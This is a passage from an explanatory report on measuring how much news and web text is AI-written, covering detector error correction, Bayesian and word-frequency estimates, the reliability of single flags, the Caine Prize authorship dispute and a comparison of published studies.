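Some studies report how many times the flagged share has grown since before ChatGPT, such as Ansari and colleagues' 10.07-fold rise at local newspapers. Dividing by the earlier share makes the problem of detector error worse, because nearly all of the flags from that period are errors. Using the same detector for both periods does not prevent this.

Suppose three detectors, each with 98% sensitivity, score articles from the same newspapers in two periods. Suppose also that AI wrote none of the articles in the earlier period and 3.4% of those in the later one.

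| False-positive rate | Flagged before | Flagged after | Multiple | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.34% | 334 | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.43% | 34 | 3.3 points |
| 1.8% | 1.8% | 5.07% | 2.8 | 3.3 points |

The newspapers are identical, and the multiple ranges from 2.8 to 334. The difference between the two flagged shares stays the same, because the false-positive term r appears in both and cancels:

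f₂ − f₁ = (s − r) × (p₂ − p₁)

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, derives this result and shows that the ratio does not simplify in the same way. Imperfect specificity distorts the ratio most when baseline prevalence is small, as it was for news before ChatGPT. The cancellation works only if the detector's error rates are the same in both periods.

For the Penn State study, the multiple can be turned around to see what it implies. If AI wrote none of the earlier articles, a rise by a factor of M means a later prevalence of

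p = (M − 1) × r ÷ (s − r)

The false-positive rate of the two-of-three vote lies between about 0.005% and 0.16%, depending on how much the detectors' errors overlap. With a sensitivity of 90%, a 10.07-fold rise in the flagged share means that AI wrote between 0.05% and 1.6% of the later articles. Publishing the two flagged shares would narrow this range considerably.

Russell and colleagues publish both shares for their opinion pieces, 0.1% in 2022 and 3.4% in 2025, and describe the change as a rise of about 25 times. Dividing the rounded shares would give 34. If the control sample had contained two flagged pieces instead of five, the multiple would have been about 85, and with eight it would have been about 21, but the difference would have stayed between 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points. The corrected share for 2025 is 3.4% in any case.

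Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. The audit found that opinion pieces at the three newspapers were 6.4 times as likely as news to be flagged (4.56% against 0.71%). Subtracting a false-positive rate of 0.1% from both raises the ratio to 7.3, so the uncorrected figure is slightly too low here.

### A Bayesian model with two detectors

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses one detector and one pair of error rates. Visokay and colleagues had two detectors, whose errors varied with the language, length and type of web page. They therefore estimated the prevalence and the error rates together in a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and narrows it with data.

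The sample covers 71 Common Crawl copies of the web, from January 2019 to August 2026. The free Pangram model scored every page, and Binoculars also scored every page containing English.

In the model, the true origin of each page is a hidden variable, and the detectors' verdicts are imperfect signs of it. Let a be 1 if the Pangram model flags a page and 0 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for Binoculars. The probability of a pair of verdicts is

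P(a, b) = p · s₁ᵃ(1 − s₁)¹⁻ᵃ · s₂ᵇ(1 − s₂)¹⁻ᵇ + (1 − p) · r₁ᵃ(1 − r₁)¹⁻ᵃ · r₂ᵇ(1 − r₂)¹⁻ᵇ

Here s₁ and r₁ are the sensitivity and false-positive rate of the Pangram model, and s₂ and r₂ are those of Binoculars. The exponents select the right factor. If the Pangram model flags the page, a is 1 and s₁ᵃ(1 − s₁)¹⁻ᵃ becomes s₁. If it doesn't, a is 0 and the expression becomes 1 − s₁. The part before the plus sign covers AI-written pages, and the part after it covers human-written ones.

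The following example uses a prevalence of 24%, sensitivities of 72% and 73%, and false-positive rates of 4.5% and 3%.

| Verdicts | AI-written pages | Human-written pages | Total | Chance that such a page is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 99% |
| Only Pangram flags | 4.7% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 58% |
| Only Binoculars flags | 4.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 69% |
| Neither flags | 1.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 2.5% |

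A researcher sees only the totals. They add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent, but the formula has five unknowns. The researcher therefore can't work out the prevalence from the web pages alone. Visokay and colleagues also use pages from the 30 crawls before 2022 to measure how often each detector flags human text, and benchmarks of AI text to measure how often it catches AI text.

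The team divided the pages into groups by language, length, type of web address (such as .com or .gov) and how many important sites link to the website. Each group has its own prevalence and false-positive rates. The team used separate sensitivities only for English and non-English pages, because the benchmarks are too small for a finer breakdown.

The last step corrects for the sample's emphasis on the most linked-to websites. These supplied 19% of the English-only pages in the control crawls but hold only about 4% of eligible pages on the web. A plain average would give them far too much influence, so the team weighted each group's prevalence by the number of pages it has on the web:

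overall prevalence = Σ (pages in group × prevalence in group) ÷ Σ (pages in group)

The model estimates that 23.6% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and 5.8% on .gov sites. These figures cover all the pages in a crawl, including old ones, and only a small part of those pages are from news sites.

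### What the model's assumptions do to the estimate

Multiplying the detectors' probabilities assumes conditional independence. This held for the two detectors' wrong flags on old pages, but they tend to miss the same AI texts. In the example, both detectors would miss the same 7.6% of AI-written pages if they were independent. On RAID they both missed about 13%. With that figure, the chance that a page neither detector flags is AI-written would be 4.3% instead of 2.5%. Assuming independence therefore overstates how strongly the lack of flags points to a human author, and so understates the prevalence. Visokay and colleagues expect the effect to be small, but have not measured it.

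It is probably small, because Binoculars contributed very little on real web pages. In the example, Binoculars also flags 61% of the pages that the Pangram model flags, but in the most recent crawls it flagged only 8% to 13% of such pages. The statistical model accounts for this by giving Binoculars a low sensitivity, about 5% before 2022 and roughly 18% afterwards, compared with 34% to 73% on the benchmarks. The estimate therefore depends mostly on one detector.

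The corrected share therefore depends heavily on the sensitivity of the Pangram model. The published fit statistics imply a sensitivity of about 97% for pages containing English before 2022 and about 93% afterwards, although Pangram detected only 72% of the AI texts in RAID. If 72% were correct for the web, the share for English-only pages would be about 43% instead of 33%.

A false-positive rate that has risen since 2022 would have the opposite effect. After the control period, a higher flagged share can come from more AI text or more wrong flags, and correct and wrong flags look the same. The model lets each error rate change only once, after 2021. If the rates could not change at all, the estimate would be 27.7%, but that version fits the data much worse. In a pilot on part of the data, the team let the false-positive rate drift from crawl to crawl. The final prevalence then fell to between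 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which version was better.

The other versions of the model that allow a single change and a trend over time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. The narrow interval around 23.6% is therefore valid only if the error rates changed once. Running Pangram 4 on a sample of 2026 pages would test this, since it flagged almost none of the old pages, but the team ran it only on the old pages and the benchmarks.

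Dividing a sample into many groups can also bias the estimated share if the priors are too weak. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) shows this for prevalence estimates from Covid-19 antibody surveys that adjust for many characteristics. When Visokay and colleagues tried several alternative priors, their estimate moved by at most 1.3 points.

### Estimating a share from word frequencies

A researcher can also skip labelling individual texts. Weixin Liang and colleagues developed a method for this in 2024. It relies on language models using some words, particularly certain adjectives, much more often than people do.

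Suppose "notable" appears in 2% of human-written articles, 10% of AI-written ones, and 3% of the articles in a new collection. The AI-written share that would produce this is (3 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 12.5%. This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with a single word as the detector. With a false-positive rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 10%, the word is too weak to judge a single article, but it can still give a good estimate of the AI-written share of 100,000 articles.

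The actual method uses many words at once. For each text x, it calculates h(x), the probability of its pattern of adjectives in human writing, and m(x), the probability of the same pattern in AI writing. It then finds the share α that makes the whole collection most probable, by maximising

Σ log[(1 − α) × h(x) + α × m(x)]

This method estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection. Because it labels no individual text, it cannot lead to a false accusation. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* reports that, in tests on collections with a known share of AI text, the estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the truth. Liang and colleagues used the method to estimate that language models had modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at major AI conferences.

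Its main weakness is that human vocabulary also changes. If human use of "notable" had risen from 2% to 2.5%, the estimate in the example would fall from 12.5% to 6.7%, so a study that still used 2% would report nearly twice the true share.

The method's false readings on papers from before ChatGPT show that the word frequencies must also fit the kind of text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* corrected for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen formula, separately for review papers and others. A study of news would need separate baselines for weather reports, match reports, obituaries and opinion pieces, and each would have to stay valid for years.

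The reference texts for AI writing can become outdated as well, since newer models write differently. The same study ran Pangram on a sample of the papers, which allows a comparison.

| Computer science papers | Word frequencies, corrected | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Review papers, 2023 | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Review papers, 2025 | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, 2023 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Other papers, 2025 | 18.9% | 23.3% |

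The word-frequency estimate is about twice Pangram's in 2023 and clearly below it in 2025. One likely reason for the 2025 gap is that newer models use fewer of the adjectives the method relies on. Light editing may explain the 2023 gap, because a writer who polishes an abstract with AI can pick up those adjectives without Pangram flagging it. Both methods show that AI use rose steeply and was more common in review papers.

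Because the method does not identify which articles are AI-written, nobody can read the suspicious ones, ask their authors about them or check whether they disclosed using AI. Russell and colleagues could not have done their check of 200 flagged articles with this method.

### How much one flag proves

The same error rates show how often a flag on a single article is wrong. The positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged article really is AI-written, is

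PPV = s × p ÷ f

and the share of flags that are wrong is one minus this, or r × (1 − p) ÷ f. For national news, with a flagged share of 0.71% and a false-positive rate of 0.10%, it is 0.10 × 0.994 ÷ 0.71, or 14%. About one flag in seven may be wrong, which is ten of the 72 flagged articles. The table repeats this for other parts of the audit and for the two ends of the interval for the false-positive rate, again with a sensitivity of 98%.

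| Articles | Flagged share | Wrong flags if the rate is 0.04% | If it is 0.10% | If it is 0.23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, three national papers | 0.71% | 6% | 14% | 32% |
| Opinion, the same papers | 4.56% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| All newspapers | 9.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |

A flag from the same detector is thus much weaker evidence against a reporter at a national newspaper than against a guest columnist there. The table also shows only averages. A flag on a formulaic market report is more likely than average to be wrong, and a flag on a long feature is probably less likely.

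Several flags on one reporter's work are stronger evidence of AI use than a single flag. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written articles and its errors are unrelated, a reporter who has written 100 articles without AI has about a 0.5% chance of two or more flags. Among 1,000 such reporters, about five would have that many by chance. Errors can also cluster on writers with an unusually predictable style, which would make repeated wrong flags more common.

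People usually hear about a flag only after somebody has searched for one. If journalists run 1,000 human-written prize stories through a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate, they should expect it to flag one by mistake, and they will write about that one.

### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026, the Caine Prize put "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza, under review. According to *The Atlantic*, the detector Pangram classified the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that Kundizeza said the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during the country's economic crisis. He also rejected the idea that differences from his earlier writing were suspicious, arguing that a writer can change style and improve over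 five years.

According to the statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the trustees interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. Instead of running another detector, they had an independent digital forensics investigator analyse the metadata of the drafts. Four Word documents from before the final submission represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. The review found no evidence that Kundizeza had used generative AI, and the trustees confirmed the award on 11 November. They also stated that detection tools alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

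The drafts are evidence that no detector has. A detector only compares the finished wording with other texts, so it can't distinguish a human story that resembles AI prose from a story that AI wrote. The arithmetic above couldn't have settled the case either, because nobody knows what share of stories submitted to the prize involve AI, or how often Pangram wrongly flags literary fiction by Zimbabwean writers. This one case doesn't provide that error rate, since the story came to attention only because it was flagged.

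In an earlier dispute in May 2026, critics accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The literary magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude, a general-purpose model, whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. The author was cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that *Granta* was only a few months early, because the newest models identify AI text about as well as Pangram. But even a more accurate model judges only the wording.

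The Caine Prize will ask for AI declarations with all submitted stories and from shortlisted writers in 2027, and will publish a process for handling future concerns, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) and the prize's own statement. Newsrooms facing a similar accusation often have better records than a literary prize, because many publishing systems save each version of an article and record who edited it and when.

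## What studies of published news have found

Russell and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of AI writing in the news. From 15 June to 15 September 2025, their software visited the news feeds of American newspapers about twice a week and downloaded up to 50 recent articles per paper each time. For a few papers, including the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, they used the ProQuest archive instead. They collected 186,507 articles from 1,528 papers. Pangram 2.0 labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, for a total of 9.1% flagged.

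### Topics, owners and languages

Average AI scores were highest for weather (27.7%), followed by science and technology (16.1%) and health (11.7%). They were lowest for war and conflict (4.3%), crime (5.2%) and religion (5.3%). Weather reports make up less than 1% of the collection and account for only about 0.2 of the 9.1 percentage points, so templated forecasts can't explain much of the total. A small language model assigned the topics, and its labels matched human judgement 77% of the time. Random mislabelling makes topics look more alike, so the real differences are probably larger.

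Ownership matters at least as much as topic. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and by CherryRoad Media, but less than 1% at those owned by Hearst and by Nash Holdings, which owns the *Washington Post*. Owners also seem to use AI for different topics. Pangram flagged 81% of weather articles at Advance Publications, 67.7% of science and technology articles at Boone, and 37.8% of sport articles at CherryRoad.

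Figures for a single owner and topic are less stable than the totals, and some of these combinations contain as few as five articles. *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated* (Tobitt, October 2025) reported on the first version of the audit, which gave 74.4% for Advance's weather articles and 32.9% for Boone's lifestyle articles. The later version gives 81% and 55.7%.

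Pangram flagged 8.0% of English articles and 31.0% of articles in other languages, about four-fifths of which are Spanish. Non-English articles make up under 5% of the collection but about 16% of the flagged articles. The translation test suggests that machine translation alone probably did not cause that gap.

### Large and small papers

Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller papers. With so many articles, chance cannot explain the difference. But articles from one newspaper share editors, owners and software, so Russell and colleagues calculated the flagged share for each paper and compared the small papers with the large ones.

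| | Circulation below 100,000 | Circulation 100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 750 | 24 |
| Average flagged share | 8.47% | 4.95% |
| Median flagged share | 2.93% | 1.75% |
| Highest flagged share | 100% | 24.74% |

Welch's t-test, which compares the average shares, gave a p-value of 0.032, so a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the true averages were equal. The Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, gave a p-value of 0.634, which is no evidence of a difference. Its published statistic implies that a randomly chosen small paper has a higher share than a randomly chosen large one only 53% of the time.

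The tests give different results because a minority of small papers have very high flagged shares, which raise the average but barely affect the ranks. A typical small paper resembles a typical large one, with a flagged share of 2% or 3%. Even the difference in averages is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 6.7 percentage points, because there are only 24 large papers. The finding that local newspapers use more AI is therefore true of the articles as a group, but of only some local newspapers.

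The flagged share for large papers also depends on how the articles are counted. It is 1.7% if every article counts equally and 4.95% if every newspaper does. The published statistics imply that about 18,000 articles came from large papers. If these include the 10,129 news articles from the three national papers, of which 0.71% were flagged, those three papers published more than half of the group's articles and lowered its flagged share.

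Circulation is a rough measure of a newspaper's size. Russell and colleagues could match only half of the newspapers to a circulation figure. The figures are for printed copies, mostly date from 2019, and sometimes come from the publishers.

### How the sample was drawn

Three-quarters of the newspaper sites on the original list had no working feed or could not be reached, so the audit covers only newspapers with working feeds. It is hard to guess whether papers without feeds use more AI or less, because they might be too poor to maintain their websites or might have changed their software. The audit includes at least one publication that hardly counts as a newspaper, the *Argonaut*, which Russell and colleagues found to be entirely AI-generated, with invented reporters.

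The software could collect at most 50 articles per visit, so it undercounted the newspapers that publish the most. A newspaper that publishes 100 articles a day adds 300 or more between visits. The limit probably did not affect most newspapers, since the average one contributed only about 122 articles over the whole summer. But if the newspapers with the largest output use less AI, the share of all published articles that involve AI is below 9.1%. The share among articles people read is probably lower still, because large newspapers have more readers.

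Local papers also print each other's articles and those of news agencies. Russell and colleagues found 16,580 articles that were identical or similar to others in the collection, most commonly from the Associated Press. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the exact copies AI-generated, compared with 14.3% of the similar articles. The higher rate could come from local papers using AI to reword shared stories, or from automated weather alerts; 404 of the articles were weather alerts from Advance. Duplicates make up 9% of the collection, so counting each text once would not much change the overall share labelled AI-generated.

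Some page text remained in the articles after cleaning. To test the effect of leftover web code, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, gave detectors the same AI texts as plain text and inside a web page. Pangram's scores did not change, while Binoculars caught 100% of the plain texts and 88.6% of those inside a web page. The study used version 3 of Pangram and the audit used version 2, but leftover code is unlikely to be a large source of error in the newspaper figures.

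### Opinion pieces

The second collection contains 44,803 opinion pieces that the three national newspapers published between August 2022 and September 2025. The flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025, and it rose at all three papers. The table compares opinion and news in the summer of 2025.

| Newspaper | Opinion pieces flagged | News articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 5.51% | 0.55% |
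| *Wall Street Journal* | 4.99% | 0.74% |
| *New York Times* | 2.94% | 1.80% |

The 1.80% share of news articles flagged at the *New York Times* is probably the least reliable, because it represents at most about 23 articles. The three papers' combined share is 0.71%, which is possible only if the *Times* supplied at most about 1,300 of the 10,129 news articles.

Most of the 219 authors whose opinion pieces Pangram flagged for AI use were occasional contributors, particularly politicians, executives and scientists. Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of the pieces by veteran columnists. When it flags a senator's piece, it cannot show whether the senator, an aide or an editor used the AI.

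About 86% of the flagged articles at these papers were labelled mixed, in news as well as opinion, compared with 43% in the whole collection. The national papers therefore seem to use AI mostly to edit or extend human writing. Only about ten of the 10,129 news articles were labelled AI-generated, and detector errors alone could account for that many.

### Ten reporters over time

Russell and colleagues also collected 20,132 articles, some from before ChatGPT's release, by ten reporters who each had at least three flagged articles in the main collection. The flagged share of these reporters' work was practically zero before the release, then 15.7% in 2023, 36.1% in 2024 and 40.4% in 2025.

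The 40.4% figure pools all the articles, and one reporter wrote 519 of the 887 flagged in 2025. Without that reporter, the share is 22.7%. Individual reporters' shares range from 2.3% to 90.1%. Because the team chose reporters who already had flagged articles, these figures don't measure how many reporters use AI. In the main collection, 1,453 of 34,608 bylines had at least one flagged article.

The reporters' older articles are a better control for local news than the 5,029 old opinion pieces, because they are largely news articles by the same people whose later work Pangram flagged. If Pangram flagged a reporter because of a naturally predictable style, it should also have flagged that person's work from 2015 or 2020. The published percentages imply that between about 6,500 and 13,000 of the articles date from before 2023, and Pangram labelled nearly all of them human.

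The test covered only ten writers, and Pangram may have seen some of the old articles during training. The test also can't rule out that a reporter's style changed after 2022, or that an editor ran the copy through a chatbot. The reporters might have known, but none of those the researchers contacted replied.

### Disclosure and factual errors

The team found no public AI policy at 186 of the 200 newspapers whose flagged articles it checked for disclosure. Twelve others allowed AI under stated conditions, and two prohibited it. The version of the paper published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, reports a smaller check, in which Russell and colleagues found five disclosures among 100 articles. That 5% rate is compatible with the 3.5% rate in the larger check.

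Each of the 200 articles came from a different newspaper, so the check is better evidence about newspapers than about articles. Advance discloses AI use in some of its many weather stories, but each Advance paper could contribute only one article to the sample. The share of all flagged articles with a disclosure may therefore be higher than 3.5%.

In a separate check, the team read 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human to look for false claims. They found false claims in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and 5 of the others, a ratio of 8.2. With samples of this size, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 20. One article about a newspaper's own history said the paper printed five days a week, when it printed twice a week. Most of the quotations in another article did not appear in the transcript of the meeting it described.

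The paper doesn't mention hiding the labels from the fact-checkers, and someone who expects errors in an AI article may search harder for them. The two groups may also come from different kinds of newspaper, so some of the gap could come from having fewer editors rather than from AI. Still, a difference of 41 to 5 is hard to explain by these effects alone.

Among flagged articles with at least one quotation of more than 50 words, 76.1% contained one that Pangram labelled human, so it seems that many reporters give AI real material to work with. The team also found 1,376 articles containing a quotation that Pangram labelled as AI, and Pangram labelled about 970 of these articles human overall. Many of these quotations may come from sources who wrote their statements with a chatbot. But Pangram is less reliable on passages this short, and even a small error rate would produce hundreds of wrong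 flags among 30,000 articles.

### Reasons to trust the flags

The newspapers' own disclosures provide some evidence independent of Pangram. According to a note under a weather story on Advance's PennLive site, quoted by Tobitt, generative AI produced the first draft and staff reviewed and edited it. Pangram found one of the audit's highest AI shares in Advance's weather coverage, so there the detector was evidently picking up chatbot text rather than an old template.

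The factual errors, the reporters' histories and the low false-positive rate on old opinion pieces (five in 5,029) also support the flags. GPTZero's results mostly matched Pangram's on a sample, but the mismatches leave the meaning of many flags unclear.

Russell and colleagues also checked whether Pangram tended to flag certain topics regardless of who wrote about them. If it did, the flags should have been uneven across topics in 2022 as well as in 2025. They found a clear difference between topics in 2025 but no significant difference in the 2022 opinion pieces. But with only five flagged pieces in 2022 and more than a dozen topics, the check could have revealed only an extreme bias.

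There is good evidence that AI was used in most of the flagged articles, but less evidence of how much it was used, especially in the 3.9% labelled mixed.

According to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), the audit's collection of articles now runs to 12 June 2026 and includes 53,138 opinion pieces. The update gives no new overall share, so the audit's main result is still 9.1%, which describes the summer of 2025.

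### News sites before and after ChatGPT

Hanley and Durumeric (2024), in *Machine-Made Media*, studied an earlier and much larger collection of 15.46 million English articles, published between January 2022 and May 2023 by 2,015 mainstream news sites and 1,059 sites that other researchers had classed as unreliable. They built their own detector from DeBERTa, a neural network for classifying text, and trained it on human articles from before ChatGPT and machine articles from 19 language models. To make the detector harder to fool, they also trained it on machine articles that other programs had partly rewritten or paraphrased.

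At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human articles from 2015. Hanley and Durumeric raised the threshold to 0.98, which reduced the rate to 1%. On six other test sets, the detector at the new threshold wrongly flagged 0.7% of human articles and caught 97.2% of machine-written ones. It caught only 63.9% of 1,000 articles that ChatGPT had rewritten from human originals.

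The share of articles flagged as synthetic rose from 0.88% in January 2022 to 1.39% in May 2023 on mainstream sites, and from 0.39% to 2.22% on unreliable sites. The starting shares are no higher than the detector's error rate, so all of those flags could be errors. Some of the flagged articles were probably automated, though, since financial news services were already using software to write market reports, which the study counts as synthetic. Opensecrets.org, which tracks money in American politics, had the highest share in January 2022, at 42.5%. ChatGPT came out ten months later, so text assembled from a database or detector errors on a particular kind of page are more likely explanations than chatbots.

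The increases are more informative than the levels if the detector's error rate stayed the same. After correction, they imply that the share of AI-written articles rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points on mainstream sites and by 1.9 to 2.9 points on unreliable ones. The lower figures assume that the detector caught 97.2% of the new AI-written articles, and the higher ones assume that it caught 63.9%.

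Hanley and Durumeric also tested whether the share of AI-written articles jumped when ChatGPT appeared, by comparing it with a statistical model's prediction from the earlier trend. The share was half a percentage point above the prediction on unreliable sites. On mainstream sites overall, it was 0.04 points above, a difference that could be due to chance, but on the least popular mainstream sites it was 0.79 points above.

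In one check that didn't use a detector, they searched for phrases that ChatGPT produces when it refuses a request or describes its limits, such as "as an AI language model". They found no articles with such phrases at the beginning of 2022 and nearly six a day by the end of April 2023. Some of the 570 articles they found may have been reports about ChatGPT that quoted such a phrase, so the count is better evidence of when AI-written news increased than of how much there was.

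### Social media posts and disinformation

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, looked for AI text in multilingual collections of disinformation. Their main collection, MultiClaim, consists of social media posts matched to claims that professional fact-checkers have checked, so it is not a sample of news. They made two detectors by training Google's open model Gemma 2 on different labelled texts. They counted a post as machine-written if one detector gave it a probability of 1.0 and the other gave it a probability above zero. The second condition is easy to meet, so the rule is close to accepting a probability of 1.0 from either detector alone. They ignored one detector's flags in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, where it wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts.

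The flagged share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, with about 25,000 posts in each year. Macko and colleagues tested the rule on five collections with known labels, and in the worst case 93% of the flagged texts were machine-written. They multiplied this by 1.85% and concluded that AI had written or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts.

That calculation is wrong because the 93% depends on how common machine text is. In the five test collections, between half and nine-tenths of the texts were machine-written. The rule's false-positive rate, which carries over better, ranged from 0.25% to 5.8%, and its sensitivity from 50% to 99%. On MultiSocial, the test collection most like the posts, the rule wrongly flagged 1.08% of human texts and caught 49.9% of machine texts. The Rogan-Gladen formula then gives

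(1.85 − 1.08) ÷ (49.9 − 1.08) = 1.6%

The result is almost the same as 1.7% only because the wrong flags happen to nearly balance the machine-written posts that the rule missed. With these error rates, only about 43% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. For 2021 the formula gives slightly less than zero, so that year's flags could all be errors.

The study's only set of news articles is English coverage of American elections from April to October 2023. The rule flagged a slightly larger share of the articles labelled fake (3.27%) than of those labelled real (2.61%). It had wrongly flagged 0.93% of human-written articles in a test collection of news, so errors probably account for only some of the flags.

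### Evidence from outside the United States

The flagged share in the Turkish study was about the same as its classifier's error rate. The AI examples are another limitation. Ozdemir produced all of them by having one model, ChatGPT 5.2, rewrite articles with instructions to keep the facts, quotations and length and to imitate the newspaper's style. This makes the examples realistic, but any AI articles from 2023 would have come from earlier models, whose style the classifier may not recognise.

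Ozdemir also describes a case in which the evidence of AI use was a factual error rather than writing style. In January 2026 a Turkish newspaper published a line-up for Fenerbahçe's football match against Aston Villa that included players who had left the club. When Ozdemir asked ChatGPT for the line-up, it listed almost the same players.

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, covered far more countries without using a detector. His source is a public collection of news sentences in random order, so there are no whole articles for a detector to score. For each language he took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each, and compared the model's ending with the real one. The comparison produced a list of words the model uses much more than journalists do. In the English test, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's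 endings and 16 of the human ones.

He then counted how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages and fell in 8, for an average increase of 15.1%. The largest increases were in Romanian (88.9%) and German (70.8%). The frequency of a comparison group of words, which the model and journalists use about equally often, fell by 4.5%.

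These percentages measure changes in word frequency, not the share of articles written by AI. If AI articles used a word 20 times as often as human ones, an AI share of only 0.8% would raise the word's frequency by 15%. Many of Juzek's words have even larger ratios, but those ratios come from a model completing half a sentence, which may behave differently from one that a journalist gives notes and a press release. Journalists can also pick up such words from reading AI text. Juzek's results are good evidence that news language changed in many countries at about the time chatbots spread, but weak evidence of how many articles chatbots wrote.

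### The studies side by side

The table lists the studies that used detectors on collections of news or similar text.

| Study | Texts | Dates | Detectors | Rule | Human control | Machine control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, news | 186,507 articles, 1,528 US newspapers | June–September 2025 | Pangram 2.0 | Label "AI" or "mixed" | 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022 | None of their own | 9.1% flagged |
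| Russell and colleagues, opinion | 44,803 pieces, three US newspapers | August 2022–September 2025 | Pangram 2.0 | Label "AI" or "mixed" | The same 5,029 pieces | None of their own | 0.1% in 2022, 3.4% in 2025 |
| Ansari and colleagues | Over 40,000 articles, mostly US outlets | 2020–2024 | Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, GPTZero | Two of three | About 17,000 *Washington Post* articles, 2012–2017 | None | 10.07-fold rise in local opinion pieces |
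| Hanley and Durumeric | 15.46 million articles, 3,074 English-language news sites | January 2022–May 2023 | Own DeBERTa classifier | Score above 0.98 | 10,000 articles from 2015, and others | Six test sets and 1,000 ChatGPT rewrites | 0.88% to 1.39% on mainstream sites |
| Macko and colleagues | Social media posts, about 25,000 a year | 2021–2023 | Two versions of Gemma 2 | One certain, the other above zero | Human texts in five benchmarks | Machine texts in the same benchmarks | 0.93% to 1.85% |
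| Ozdemir | About 3,500 articles, three Turkish newspapers | 2023–2026 | Own BERT classifier | More likely of two labels | Articles from 2021 | ChatGPT rewrites of them | 2.5% flagged on average |

The apparent rise in AI's share of the news, from about 1% in early 2022 to 9% in 2025, is misleading because nearly everything else differs between the studies too. Hanley and Durumeric looked for articles written almost entirely by a machine, so their figure is best compared with the 5.2% that the newspaper audit labelled AI-generated, not the audit's 9.1%. Their collection includes CNN and Reuters, while the audit consists mostly of local American papers. Their detector also missed about a third of ChatGPT's rewrites. Much of their 0.88% for early 2022 is probably error or old-fashioned automation, while errors account for only about 0.1 percentage points of the audit's 9.1% if the error rate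 on opinion pieces applies throughout.

A change within one study that uses the same detector and publications throughout is better evidence of growth than a difference between studies. One study tracked the opinion pages of the three national newspapers this way and found a rise far larger than the detector's errors.

### Newspapers and the rest of the web

Estimates for the whole web are much higher. Dolezal and colleagues sampled English-language pages that the Internet Archive first captured between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran Pangram 3 on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025 it classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that Graphite, averaging three detectors, estimated the AI share of new articles at 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and that the estimated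 share has stayed at about half since early 2025.

Bestvater and colleagues flagged 10% of all English-language pages in a July 2026 crawl, and 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence, because their figure covers new sites in a single period, while Bestvater's covers all pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026. The share also varied by type of site. In 2026, Pew's detector flagged about 9% of pages on .com addresses and about 1% on .edu and .gov addresses, a small increase for the last two from between 0.2% and 0.6% before ChatGPT.

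The study by Dolezal and colleagues is the closest match to the newspaper audit, since both used a commercial version of Pangram in 2025 and counted partial AI use. The audit's 9.1% for newspapers is about a quarter of the study's 35% for the web. This ratio is approximate, because the detector versions differ and a single paragraph is less likely than a whole article to contain both human and AI writing. A gap of that size is still plausible, since new websites include a lot of marketing text that no journalist or editor handles.
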